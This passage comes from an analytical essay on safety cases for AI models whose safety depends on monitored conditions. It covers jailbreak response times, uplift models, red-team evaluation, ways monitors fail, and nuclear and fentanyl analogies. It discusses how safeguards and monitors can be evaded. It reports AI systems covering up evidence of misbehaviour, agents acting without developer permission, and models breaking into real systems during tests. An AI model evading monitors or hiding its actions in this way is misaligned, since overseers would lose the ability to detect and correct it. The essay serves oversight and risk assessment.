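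In the running example, the developer reviews logins daily and suspends a suspicious account within an hour, so an outsider could use a verified account for up to 25 hours even if the first review catches them. That response is fast enough if preparing an attack takes three days. The developer retests for new jailbreaks monthly and has 24 hours to block any it finds, so a jailbreak could work for up to about 32 days. If an attacker needs only a week, this is more than three weeks too slow. Blocking the jailbreak in one hour instead of 24 would barely help, and the developer would have to retest at least every six days.

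A developer can sometimes take longer to decide on a response than to carry it out. Anthropic received the US government's order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. ABC News reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) that both were offline by about 12:10 am, less than seven hours later. CNAS, an American security think tank, says in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) that the government stepped in because Anthropic did not immediately fix the reported jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic thought the finding too minor to justify a recall, and it may well have been right. But if a jailbreak is serious, this kind of argument uses up time the developer needs to respond.

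Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Two of its four criteria concern speed: how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain the technique. Anthropic promises to begin preliminary mitigations for the worst class immediately "upon confirmation of severity", but gives no deadline for confirming it. It is also creating a team to watch for reports around the clock. Its example of the worst class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, and by then it is too late to respond before harm occurs.

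### Measuring how hard the safeguards are to evade

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) builds a response time into the safety case. Its hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The top-level claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant does not raise expected harm above a chosen threshold.

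The developer first needs to know how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm, and a red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve relating time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled.

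Account bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. It tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their scores. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to get new accounts past customer verification, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods the testers can't use. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates from them.

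Clymer and colleagues want any error in the test to overestimate the danger. Testers may start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker needs particular answers in order. Testers may also buy jailbreaks on black markets. Contractors earn a bonus for raising the estimated risk. They own no shares in the developer, because a shareholder might not want to find a reason to delay the release.

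The safety case also depends on the claim that the testers are, on average, more skilled than the attackers. This is plausible when the attackers are novices, but the developer in the running example must also consider professional criminals, so it would need much better testers or a weaker claim.

### From evasion effort to risk

To turn these curves into an estimate of risk, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model. In any scenario, the risk is:

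*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, with the integral running from zero to infinity

- *R* is the expected damage per year.
- *a* is the expected number of attempts per year. An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause the harm.
- *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- *t* is the time someone invests in an attempt.
- *f*(*t*) is the probability density of *t*, which describes how common attempts of each length are.
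- *p*(*t*) is the probability that an attempt of length *t* succeeds.

The integral is the average chance of success over attempts of all lengths. The success curve *p* depends on the help available, so there are three versions of it: *p*<sub>none</sub> with no assistant, *p*<sub>pre</sub> with an assistant that has no safeguards, and *p*<sub>post</sub> with the safeguarded assistant. The uplift *U* is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

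*U* = *R*<sub>post</sub> − *R*<sub>none</sub> = *aD* ∫ [*p*<sub>post</sub>(*t*) − *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*

The paper's equation for *R*<sub>none</sub> contains *p*<sub>pre</sub>, which appears to be a misprint. The formula above uses *p*<sub>none</sub> instead, as the paper's definitions require. With *p*<sub>pre</sub>, the uplift would be negative whenever the safeguards worked.

The red team's results enter through *p*<sub>post</sub>. The model assumes that safeguards slow attackers down without changing what they ask for:

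*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of requests fulfilled, *Q* is the number a novice would make per day without safeguards, and *E*(*r*) is the total time spent evading safeguards to get *r* answers. The paper treats *E*(*r*) as a random variable because some people will evade safeguards faster than others. Suppose a novice makes two requests a day and the safeguards add one day per request. Work that would have taken 45 days involves 90 requests, so the safeguards add 90 days and the work takes 135.

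The following figures are invented. There are 100 attempts a year, of which 80 last 45 days and 20 last 135 days.

| Scenario | Chance of success in 45 days | Chance of success in 135 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.1% | 1% | 0.28 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 20% | 8 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.5% | 5% | 1.4 |

The uplift is 1.4 − 0.28 = 1.12 successes a year, multiplied by the damage *D* from each. Without safeguards, it would be 7.72 successes a year, multiplied by *D*. Most of the reduction comes from people giving up. The safeguarded assistant can still raise someone's chance of success to 5%, but only one attempt in five lasts long enough to reach that level.

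Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false but think all can be made conservative. For hacking, the most doubtful assumption is that the number of attempts is fixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates three kinds of uplift: more attacks, a higher chance of success per attack, and more valuable or better defended targets. If the assistant in the table also doubled the number of attempts, the uplift would rise to 2.52 successes a year.

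Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, allow for this in their cyber model. For each route of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. They scale the AI-assisted harm by a factor of 1 for a public online service, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for published weights. The developer in the running example vets its customers, so it would like to use a low factor. But Anterola and colleagues chose all their parameter values for illustration, and they consider the evidence weakest on how much each form of release changes the risk.

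### Three months to cross the threshold

The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe follows three policies. It launches the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and it continues the red-team evaluation throughout deployment. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer corrects the deployment within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

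Some of this already happens. In 2025, Anthropic reported that it ran a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful answers, and paid outside firms to watch forums and black markets for signs of them. It had also prepared various rapid responses.

Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment many times to find out whether a month is fast enough. Novices begin their attempts at random moments. At a chosen point, a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant helps everyone as much as it would without safeguards. Novices who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and advance faster.

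In the published example, the risk crosses the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears. The delay occurs because most novices still need weeks or months to complete an attempt, even with a perfect jailbreak. A one-month correction period therefore fits within the available time.

But under the policy, the month starts only when the developer identifies the risk. Detection must therefore take less than about two months, which leaves no margin. If the developer applied the engineers' rule of thumb and used only half of the three months, it would have about two weeks for detection.

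The paper isn't consistent about when the month starts. A footnote counts the time needed to notice the risk as part of the month. In the summary, the developer acts within a month of finding that risk is "increasing towards the threshold", but in the full argument it acts within a month of finding risk "above the threshold". A developer that followed the full argument's wording could keep its promise and still spend a month above the threshold, so a safety case should define exactly when the month starts.

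The three-month figure comes from illustrative settings and doesn't apply to any real model. Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and the one-month correction period is an arbitrary placeholder. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt. If news of the jailbreak attracted more attackers, the risk would cross the threshold sooner.

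Restricting access also doesn't stop an attacker from using working code they obtained beforehand.

### Whether the safeguards will stay in place

The main argument has three branches. One claims that the assistant can raise risk above the threshold only by helping novices along the chosen route. The other two separate a conditional claim from a claim about its condition:

- If safeguards are kept in place and the developer follows its policies, risk stays below the threshold.
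- Safeguards will be kept in place.

The first of these rests on the red-team evaluation, the uplift model, the simulation and the promise to respond within a month. The second needs evidence about the developer, and the paper offers much less. It cites the developer's commitments and adds that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards.

This overlooks failures inside the company. Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for eleven months on its contractor platforms, and no outsider had removed them. A developer would need evidence that it tests for such gaps and that nobody can disable a safeguard without approval.

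The second claim also has two versions. In the summary, the claim is that the safeguards will stay in place and "maintain effectiveness", while in the full argument it is only that they will stay in place or improve. The difference matters because a filter can stay on after attackers have learned to get past it. The continuous evaluation should catch this, but only if the developer keeps running it.

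The conditional claim also depends on the developer following its policies, and the only evidence that it will correct a dangerous deployment within a month is the policy requiring it to. Clymer and colleagues recommend drills before deployment, which would be better evidence, but they don't make them part of the safety case. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for exercises to test incident plans, including plans for revoking access and returning to an earlier version of a model, before companies adopt them widely. Drills should include the decision to restrict access, since a team that has practised only the technical steps may still lose days waiting for someone to authorise them.

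### Threats that move faster

Clymer and colleagues mostly consider harms that take days or weeks of work with the assistant. They accept that a month is too slow if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within a few days, and they leave such threats as an open problem. They also expect this kind of safety case to be hard to justify when a few requests can cause serious harm.

The running example may well belong in this category. If a jailbroken model can write a working attack in an afternoon, even a daily retest is too slow. By the time the developer sees any sign of the attack, the customer may have copied the code and stopped using the service.

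Automation can shorten some responses. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects incidents while an AI agent is working, contains them, repairs the damage and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. Its checks take a small fraction of the agent's running time, and containment and repair typically take about as long as the agent's task. This is fast enough to stop an agent that is still working in an environment the software can control, but it would not help with code that a customer has already taken out of that environment.

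Software could also suspend an account at the first suspicious request, before anyone investigates. The suspension would then not have to wait for a human decision, but it would interrupt more honest customers. The software would still have to recognise the request as suspicious, which a good jailbreak may prevent.

If none of these responses is fast enough, the developer has to make the failure less likely or less damaging, for example by withholding the most dangerous functions or offering them to fewer customers. Clymer and colleagues also mention measures outside the service, such as using AI to find and fix flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them. Otherwise, the developer has to accept the residual risk.

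### How much monitoring reduces expected harm

A simple calculation shows how detection and response work together. All the figures are invented. Suppose a condition fails 0.5 times a year on average, and the developer catches 80% of failures in time. A missed failure causes 100 units of harm and a caught one causes 5, because some damage occurs before the fallback action takes effect. Expected harm per year is:

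0.5 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100) = 12 units

Without monitoring, every failure would cause 100 units, so the expected harm would be 0.5 × 100 = 50 units a year.

Of the 12 units of harm a year, 10 come from failures that the developer misses. Halving the harm from caught failures would prevent only 1 unit a year, while halving the share of missed failures, from 20% to 10%, would prevent 4.75. Missed and caught failures contribute equal harm at a detection rate of about 95%, and above that rate the developer gains more from limiting the harm in the failures it catches.

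To see the effect of response time, suppose a caught failure causes 5 units of harm for each day between the failure and the fallback action, up to 100 units. The original calculation then corresponds to a one-day response.

| Share of failures caught | Harm per year with a 6-hour response | With a 1-day response | With a 7-day response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25.3 | 26.3 | 33.8 |
| 80% | 10.5 | 12.0 | 24.0 |
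| 95% | 3.1 | 4.9 | 19.1 |
| 99% | 1.1 | 3.0 | 17.8 |

If the developer catches 80% of failures, cutting the response time from a day to six hours makes little difference. But with a seven-day response, raising the detection rate from 80% to 99% lowers expected harm only from 24 to 17.8, because a caught failure still does 35 units of harm. If the response takes 20 days or more, a caught failure does as much harm as a missed one.

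But harm may not build up steadily. If an attacker does all 100 units of damage in the first hour, every response in the table is too late, and expected harm stays at 50 no matter how many failures the developer detects. The developer can then reduce expected harm only by preventing failures or limiting the damage each one can do.

False alarms also do harm. If each one suspends customers who are defending their own networks and does 1 unit of harm, 38 false alarms a year would cancel the whole benefit of monitoring in the original calculation. Clymer and colleagues raise a similar concern about evaluations so cautious that they keep "crying wolf".

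Monitoring might also encourage the developer to take more risks elsewhere, for example by vetting customers less carefully. In the original calculation, monitoring lowers the average harm per failure from 100 units to 24. If weaker precautions raised failures from 0.5 a year to more than about 2.1, expected harm would be higher than with the old precautions and no monitoring.

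## When a reviewer should accept the strategy

A developer that relies on monitored conditions is asking a reviewer to approve a system that may become unsafe, on the promise that it will notice and respond. Even if the tests show that the system is safe while the conditions hold, the promise depends on seven further premises:

1. The developer has identified the important conditions.
2. It can observe when one of them fails.
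3. It can then restore the condition or withdraw access.
4. It can do so in time.
5. Any harm done in the meantime is tolerable.
6. The monitor does not fail for the same reason as the condition.
7. The developer will act despite the cost.

The argument needs all seven premises. Premises 2 to 6 can hold for one condition and fail for another, so the reviewer should check them against each row of the developer's register. For example, even excellent monitoring of the tool list doesn't cover assumptions about attackers. The reviewer should check premise 1 separately, because a condition that nobody has listed has no monitor.

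### Seeing a failure and undoing it

In the running example, the developer can see an untested tool but not a secret jailbreak. A critic of premise 2 could say that monitoring is least needed for the failures it detects best, since the developer can often prevent those. The developer can reply that monitoring is enough if the failures it misses are rare or do little damage. That is a fair reply, but it needs evidence from a source other than the monitor. If secret jailbreaks account for 70% of the expected harm, perfect monitoring of everything else can remove at most 30%.

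Premise 3 requires a safe way to stop. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) distinguishes safe failures from unsafe ones. A failed train that stops has failed safely, and the operator can take it out of service and repair it. Suspending a customer's account can be unsafe, because a hospital using the model to fight off an attack would lose its help during the attack. The developer could move such customers to a weaker model instead. Neither suspending an account nor switching it to a weaker model would recover attack code that a customer had already copied.

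A developer can measure how fast it responds, but it has to guess how fast attackers work, and its guess for premise 4 may go out of date. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a jailbreak into an attack when the service launches, and better AI halves that time every six months. A ten-day response would be fast enough at launch but too slow within ten months. The developer should treat the attackers' speed as another condition to monitor, and time its own testers again whenever a stronger model becomes available.

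To accept premise 5, a reviewer must accept that some harm will get through. The people who suffer it may never have agreed to the risk, and the average harm doesn't show whether a catastrophe is possible. A steady loss of $10 million a year has the same average as a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing $10 billion, but only the steady loss gives the developer a chance to learn and correct its mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby think recovering from failures is a reasonable strategy where some failures are acceptable, but not where the harm is irreversible or too large for society to bear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, likewise makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats.

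The developer can point out that every useful product does some harm, and that defenders would suffer more attacks without the model. These points are persuasive if the possible harm has a limit. A reviewer should ask the developer to state that limit and explain what keeps the harm below it.

### A monitor that fails with its condition

The calculations for a silent monitor assumed that it misses failures at a known rate. Premise 6 matters because one fault can both break the condition and stop the monitor from detecting the break. For example, the setting that turned off Anthropic's bioweapon filters for contractors had also disabled the logs.

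Suppose a condition has a 10% chance of failing and the monitor is down 1% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both is 0.1%. If one in five failures of the condition also disables the monitor, the chance rises to about 2.1%. Testing the monitor while the condition holds would not reveal this dependence.

A supplier can also be a shared cause of failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that all four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during hacking tests came from evaluations built by the same partner. If a developer had asked this partner both to isolate the tests and to confirm the isolation, the same mistake might have affected both.

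The model itself may also interfere with the monitor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, argued in October 2026 that developers should protect monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Earlier that year, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from the research group Redwood Research, also found several.

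Bloomfield and Rushby propose guarding AI components with simpler, different ones, ending with conventional software that engineers can fully check. In the running example, a plain program that blocks network connections would be a better final safeguard than a second language model reading the first one's output, because the same argument may fool both models. Full independence is rarely possible, but a reviewer can ask what the condition and its monitor share, including staff, suppliers, logs and budget, and count them as one safeguard if they share something important.

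### Acting despite the cost

A developer bears the whole cost of suspending its service but only part of the cost of an attack. Suppose an alarm means there is a 5% chance of an attack that would do $1 billion of damage, of which the developer would have to pay $100 million. Waiting then costs society $50 million on average, and the developer $5 million. If a suspension would cost the developer $20 million, society would be better off with the suspension, but the developer would save $15 million on average by waiting.

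Developers reply that they have made safety decisions against their commercial interests before. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a dispute about this between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but held back general release until June, and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. Its biological filters are so strict that competitors advertise their own looser ones. Calvin cites Anthropic's retreat from its unilateral safety commitments, which Amodei defends as necessary for flexibility.

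Amodei's examples are evidence that the company will give up money for safety. But the two about models involve delaying or limiting a product, which is easier than withdrawing one that customers depend on. Anthropic did withdraw a product when it suspended Fable 5 in June, but it did so because the government ordered it to. Anthropic can also rewrite its safety policy at any time, so thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy rests mainly on trust.

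A better reply is to leave fewer decisions to the developer. Software could suspend the service automatically when an indicator fires or a review runs late, and an outside body could decide when to restore it. This would help only if the developer also needed outside approval to change the software or the threshold. Without these controls, premise 7 depends on the developer's character and finances, either of which can change after the reviewer approves the deployment.

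### Conditions nobody has listed

The release could help attackers even if all four conditions in the running example hold. A verified customer could use the model, with its tested tools, to find hundreds of flaws in common software and publish them before they are fixed. Nobody would have resold an account or evaded a safeguard, but the developer would have failed to list the condition that customers keep their findings private until a fix is available.

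Many accidents follow this pattern. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that complex systems often fail because parts that each work correctly interact unexpectedly, and that engineers often miss these interactions because they draw the system's boundary too narrowly. Their examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They expect AI to make the problem worse, because a system that works in ordinary language becomes more deeply involved in the organisation around it.

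A critic can therefore say that premise 1 is impossible to establish, since nobody can list what they haven't thought of. The best reply is that the list only has to include everything likely to cause severe harm, and that the developer can present evidence about how well it searched. Anthropic's August report makes this step explicit by including "threat modeling is sufficient" among its eight main claims about misalignment, which gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge.

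A reviewer can test a claim that the list of conditions is complete by having two teams list conditions separately and comparing the results, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by seeing how many they catch twice. If one team lists 12 conditions, the other lists 10 and they have eight in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, of which they have found 14 between them. If they have only four in common, the estimate rises to 30, of which they have found 18. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to think of the same conditions, so the test can show that a list is poor but can't prove that it is complete.

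### Outside review, gradual release, incident detection and safety margins

Outside review is one of several precautions that offer some protection against unlisted conditions, because it can find them before launch. Barrett and colleagues recommend having challengers from outside the company search for defeaters, with the explicit goal of finding flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. The review of DeepMind's scheming safety case supports this, since DeepMind had missed half of the defeaters the reviewers listed.

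Gradual release limits how many people an unlisted failure can affect and gives the developer time to notice it. But early use without incidents is weak evidence against rare harms. If ten customers use the model for three months without an incident, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one incident per ten customer-months. With 1,000 customers, that could still mean about 100 incidents a month. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) relied partly on Claude Opus 4.6 having been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is good evidence against frequent, obvious harm but weak evidence against anything rare or hidden.

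General incident detection, such as a hotline for victims and researchers, can reveal a failure whatever its cause. But it usually works only after someone has been hurt and realizes it.

Safety margins protect against being somewhat wrong about a known quantity. A developer that assumes attackers are twice as good as its testers is protected if attackers turn out to be moderately better than expected, but not if customers publish flaws too early. Margins that limit the model's reach protect against more kinds of problems. For example, a daily cap on the number of flaws a customer can search for would reduce the damage from a stolen account, an unlisted condition or a mistake in the tests.

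These precautions can make an unlisted failure smaller or slower, but none establishes premise 1. A reviewer should demand more of them as the worst plausible harm grows.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argued in its August report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Its argument combines claims about what the models can do, whether they are misaligned, and whether monitoring and other protections would prevent the harm if they were. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

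They thought Anthropic was probably right, mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

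This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions before publication.

The review is a warning to anyone who wants to rely on monitored conditions, because a system can be safe for reasons that have little to do with its monitoring. As models become more capable, developers will be less able to argue that their systems are safe because their capabilities are limited, and will have to rely more on monitoring. The developer in the running example already has to do this, because its model is assumed to be dangerous.

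Two more of METR's reviews concern the risk that AI will speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with an earlier Anthropic conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the company's original report. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If so, a reassessment trigger failed to fire even though the company was looking for it.

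### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

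| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

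These arrangements make premises 2 and 6 much easier to check, since an insider can see whether a monitor is running and what it shares with the condition. They help less with premise 7, because the companies choose their evaluators and none of the published terms lets an evaluator suspend a model.

Redactions also limit how far anyone else can rely on the results. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate project that began earlier, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details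 would give others a roadmap for going faster. That may be a good reason to redact them, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement instead of examining the evidence.

The ban on seeing customer data would be a bigger problem in the running example, where the first condition is about who uses the accounts. An evaluator who can't examine the accounts can't tell whether customers have resold any. The evaluator could instead plant false applications and suspicious logins, and measure how many the developer catches.

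Evaluators also create risks. In 2026, attackers stole a METR access key for public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The developer should include evaluators in its list of authorised users and monitor their access as it does other users'.

### Operating limits at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants offer a working model of prescribed responses. Federal regulations (10 CFR 50.36) require each plant's licence to include "limiting conditions for operation", which set the minimum performance of the equipment needed for safety. When a plant no longer meets one of these conditions, the operator must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy the licence allows.

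The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors give each remedy a completion time. For example, a plant normally has two emergency diesel generators in case it loses outside power:

| Situation | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| One generator is out of service | Restore it | 72 hours |
| Both are out of service | Restore one | 2 hours |
| The operator misses the deadline | Bring the reactor to hot standby, then cold shutdown | 6 hours, then 36 hours |

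The commission bases the 72 hours on the remaining power sources, a reasonable time for repairs and the low probability of an accident in that period, so the operator doesn't have to debate during a breakdown whether the fault is serious enough to act on. A missed test normally counts as a failure to meet the condition, but the operator gets a grace period to carry it out. The limits are part of the licence, so the operator can't relax them without the regulator's approval. These rules answer much of the objection to premise 7.

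They don't answer all of it. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the pressure boundary, but the operators mostly watched the total leakage from unknown sources. That total had stayed below its limit, but it was a poor proxy for leakage through the boundary.

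The commission's staff had suspected cracking and had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until mid-February. The commission's own inspector general concluded that they did so largely to spare the owner the cost. Even a regulator with full legal power may hesitate when a shutdown is expensive.

The nuclear case differs from AI in other ways. Engineers understand how generators fail and have decades of data on how often, whereas the completion times in the AI register are guesses. Unlike an impostor, a broken generator doesn't try to look healthy. And no AI regulator has approved the running example's limits or can stop the developer from changing them. A reviewer can reasonably ask an AI developer to copy the format of the nuclear rules, but shouldn't assume that the developer's numbers deserve the same trust.

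### Restricted fentanyl medicines

Access controls for dangerous medicines are closer to customer verification. Some fast-acting fentanyl medicines, which patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose, are for cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock. They can kill people who aren't used to opioids. In December 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a joint programme to restrict them. Prescribers, pharmacies and distributors had to complete training and enrol, and the manufacturers had to assess the programme regularly and report to the FDA.

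*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products* (Rollman, Heyward et al., 2019) examined 4,877 pages of programme documents obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Analyses of insurance claims in those documents suggested that about 35% to 55% of the patients were not opioid-tolerant. These figures may be too high, because claims can miss opioids that a patient obtained in other ways. Even so, the programme verified who prescribed the medicines without ensuring that the right patients received them.

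The monitoring worked in that it revealed the problem, but the response was slow. The FDA convened outside advisers in 2018. In December 2020, nine years after the programme's approval, it required prescribers to document a patient's opioid tolerance with each outpatient prescription and the manufacturers to set up a patient registry.

The manufacturers also had a conflict of interest, since they ran the programme and profited from each prescription. In 2019, a jury convicted the founder of one manufacturer, Insys, and four former colleagues of a racketeering conspiracy that involved bribing doctors to prescribe its product. Premise 6 failed in an unusually direct way here, because Insys helped to fund and run the system meant to restrain prescribing while its executives were bribing doctors to prescribe.

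An AI developer has some advantages over the FDA. Doctors may legally prescribe a medicine for unapproved uses, and the FDA doesn't regulate their individual decisions, whereas a developer can see each request as it arrives, refuse it, and suspend a customer in minutes. However, a bad prescription usually endangers one patient, while a single misused answer might endanger thousands of people. A developer also has even more control over its own monitoring than the manufacturers did, because it usually doesn't have to send the results to a regulator.

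The nuclear rules link each failure to an action and a deadline, which the fentanyl programme did not do for years. If a developer can show good monitoring but can't say what result would oblige it to act, a reviewer should expect a record like the fentanyl programme's.

### The running example

A reviewer should reject the developer's safety case as it stands. Its first three conditions do fairly well on premises 2 and 3, except for resold accounts and stolen weights. The fourth condition does not, and the developer would respond to a new jailbreak far too slowly to prevent an attack that could do great harm.

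The reviewer could accept a smaller release. The developer would include the functions that help find and repair flaws but withhold those that turn a flaw into a working attack, so that a jailbreak alone would not supply them. It would start with a few dozen customers, require them to keep their findings private until a fix exists, and add its own staff, suppliers and evaluators to the login review. An outside body would have to approve any return to service after a suspension. Finding flaws still helps attackers, so the developer would also need to show that this help is tolerable, for example because other public models already provide most of it. Approval of the release should lapse after a fixed period or if the monitoring stops.

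### Openly released weights

A reviewer should reject the strategy for a model whose weights the developer intends to publish. Anyone can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own machines. The developer can't observe most failures of its conditions and can't reverse any of them, so premises 2 and 3 fail. A licence that forbids misuse doesn't change this, because criminals can ignore it.

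A developer might still justify an open release without this strategy by showing that the model is too weak to cause severe harm, even after skilled people have fine-tuned it and given it better tools. This argument from inability would need a wide margin, because people will keep finding ways to get more out of the model and the developer can't recall it. Monitoring could warn defenders or inform the decision about the next model, but it can't support the claim that this one is safe.

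### Use inside the developer's company

Internal use looks like the best setting for monitored conditions, because the developer employs the users, owns the computers and can read the logs without intruding on customers. The developer can also stop an AI agent before the agent's work reaches anyone else.

The main difficulty is that the model may have access to the systems that monitor it. AI agents already do much of the engineering work at AI companies (METR, 2026), and that may include work on the monitoring software. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risk that agents used inside these companies might operate without their developers' knowledge or permission. In a later progress report, METR judged that periodically assessing a whole company was much more promising for misalignment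 risks than assessing a single model at its public release. Periodic company-wide assessments suit this problem because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it.

A reviewer should accept the strategy for internal work whose effects the developer can reverse, such as writing code that a person or a simple program checks before it runs. The monitors should be out of the model's reach, and outside testers should have tried to defeat them. The reviewer should not accept the strategy for work that would let the model change its own monitoring, copy its weights or train its successor without independent checks. METR's findings at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that monitoring alone isn't yet enough to show that such work is safe, so the developer would also have to show that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm.

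### A threat that a few answers could enable

Suppose three answers from a model would be enough for someone to cause a catastrophe. By the time the developer notices a successful request, the attacker has the answers and no longer needs the model. Premises 3, 4 and 5 then fail, so a reviewer should reject a safety case for this model if it relies on responding after the safeguards have failed.

Monitoring can still help prevent harm if it reacts to failed attempts. Suppose each harmful request has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, and software closes an account after its tenth blocked request. The chance that an attacker gets three answers from one account is then about 1 in 5,000. With 50 accounts, the chance that at least one yields three answers is about 1%, which may still be far too high if the result could be a catastrophe. The calculation also depends on the attempts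 being independent. An attacker with a reliable jailbreak, perhaps bought from someone else or developed on another model, would get all three answers in three attempts, leaving no blocked requests for the software to detect.

The developer therefore has to keep the answers out of reach by other means, such as removing the dangerous knowledge from the model or not offering the model to anyone who might misuse it. If the developer can show that these measures are sufficient, the reviewer can accept the release on that basis, with monitoring as an extra precaution. Otherwise, the developer should not release the model.
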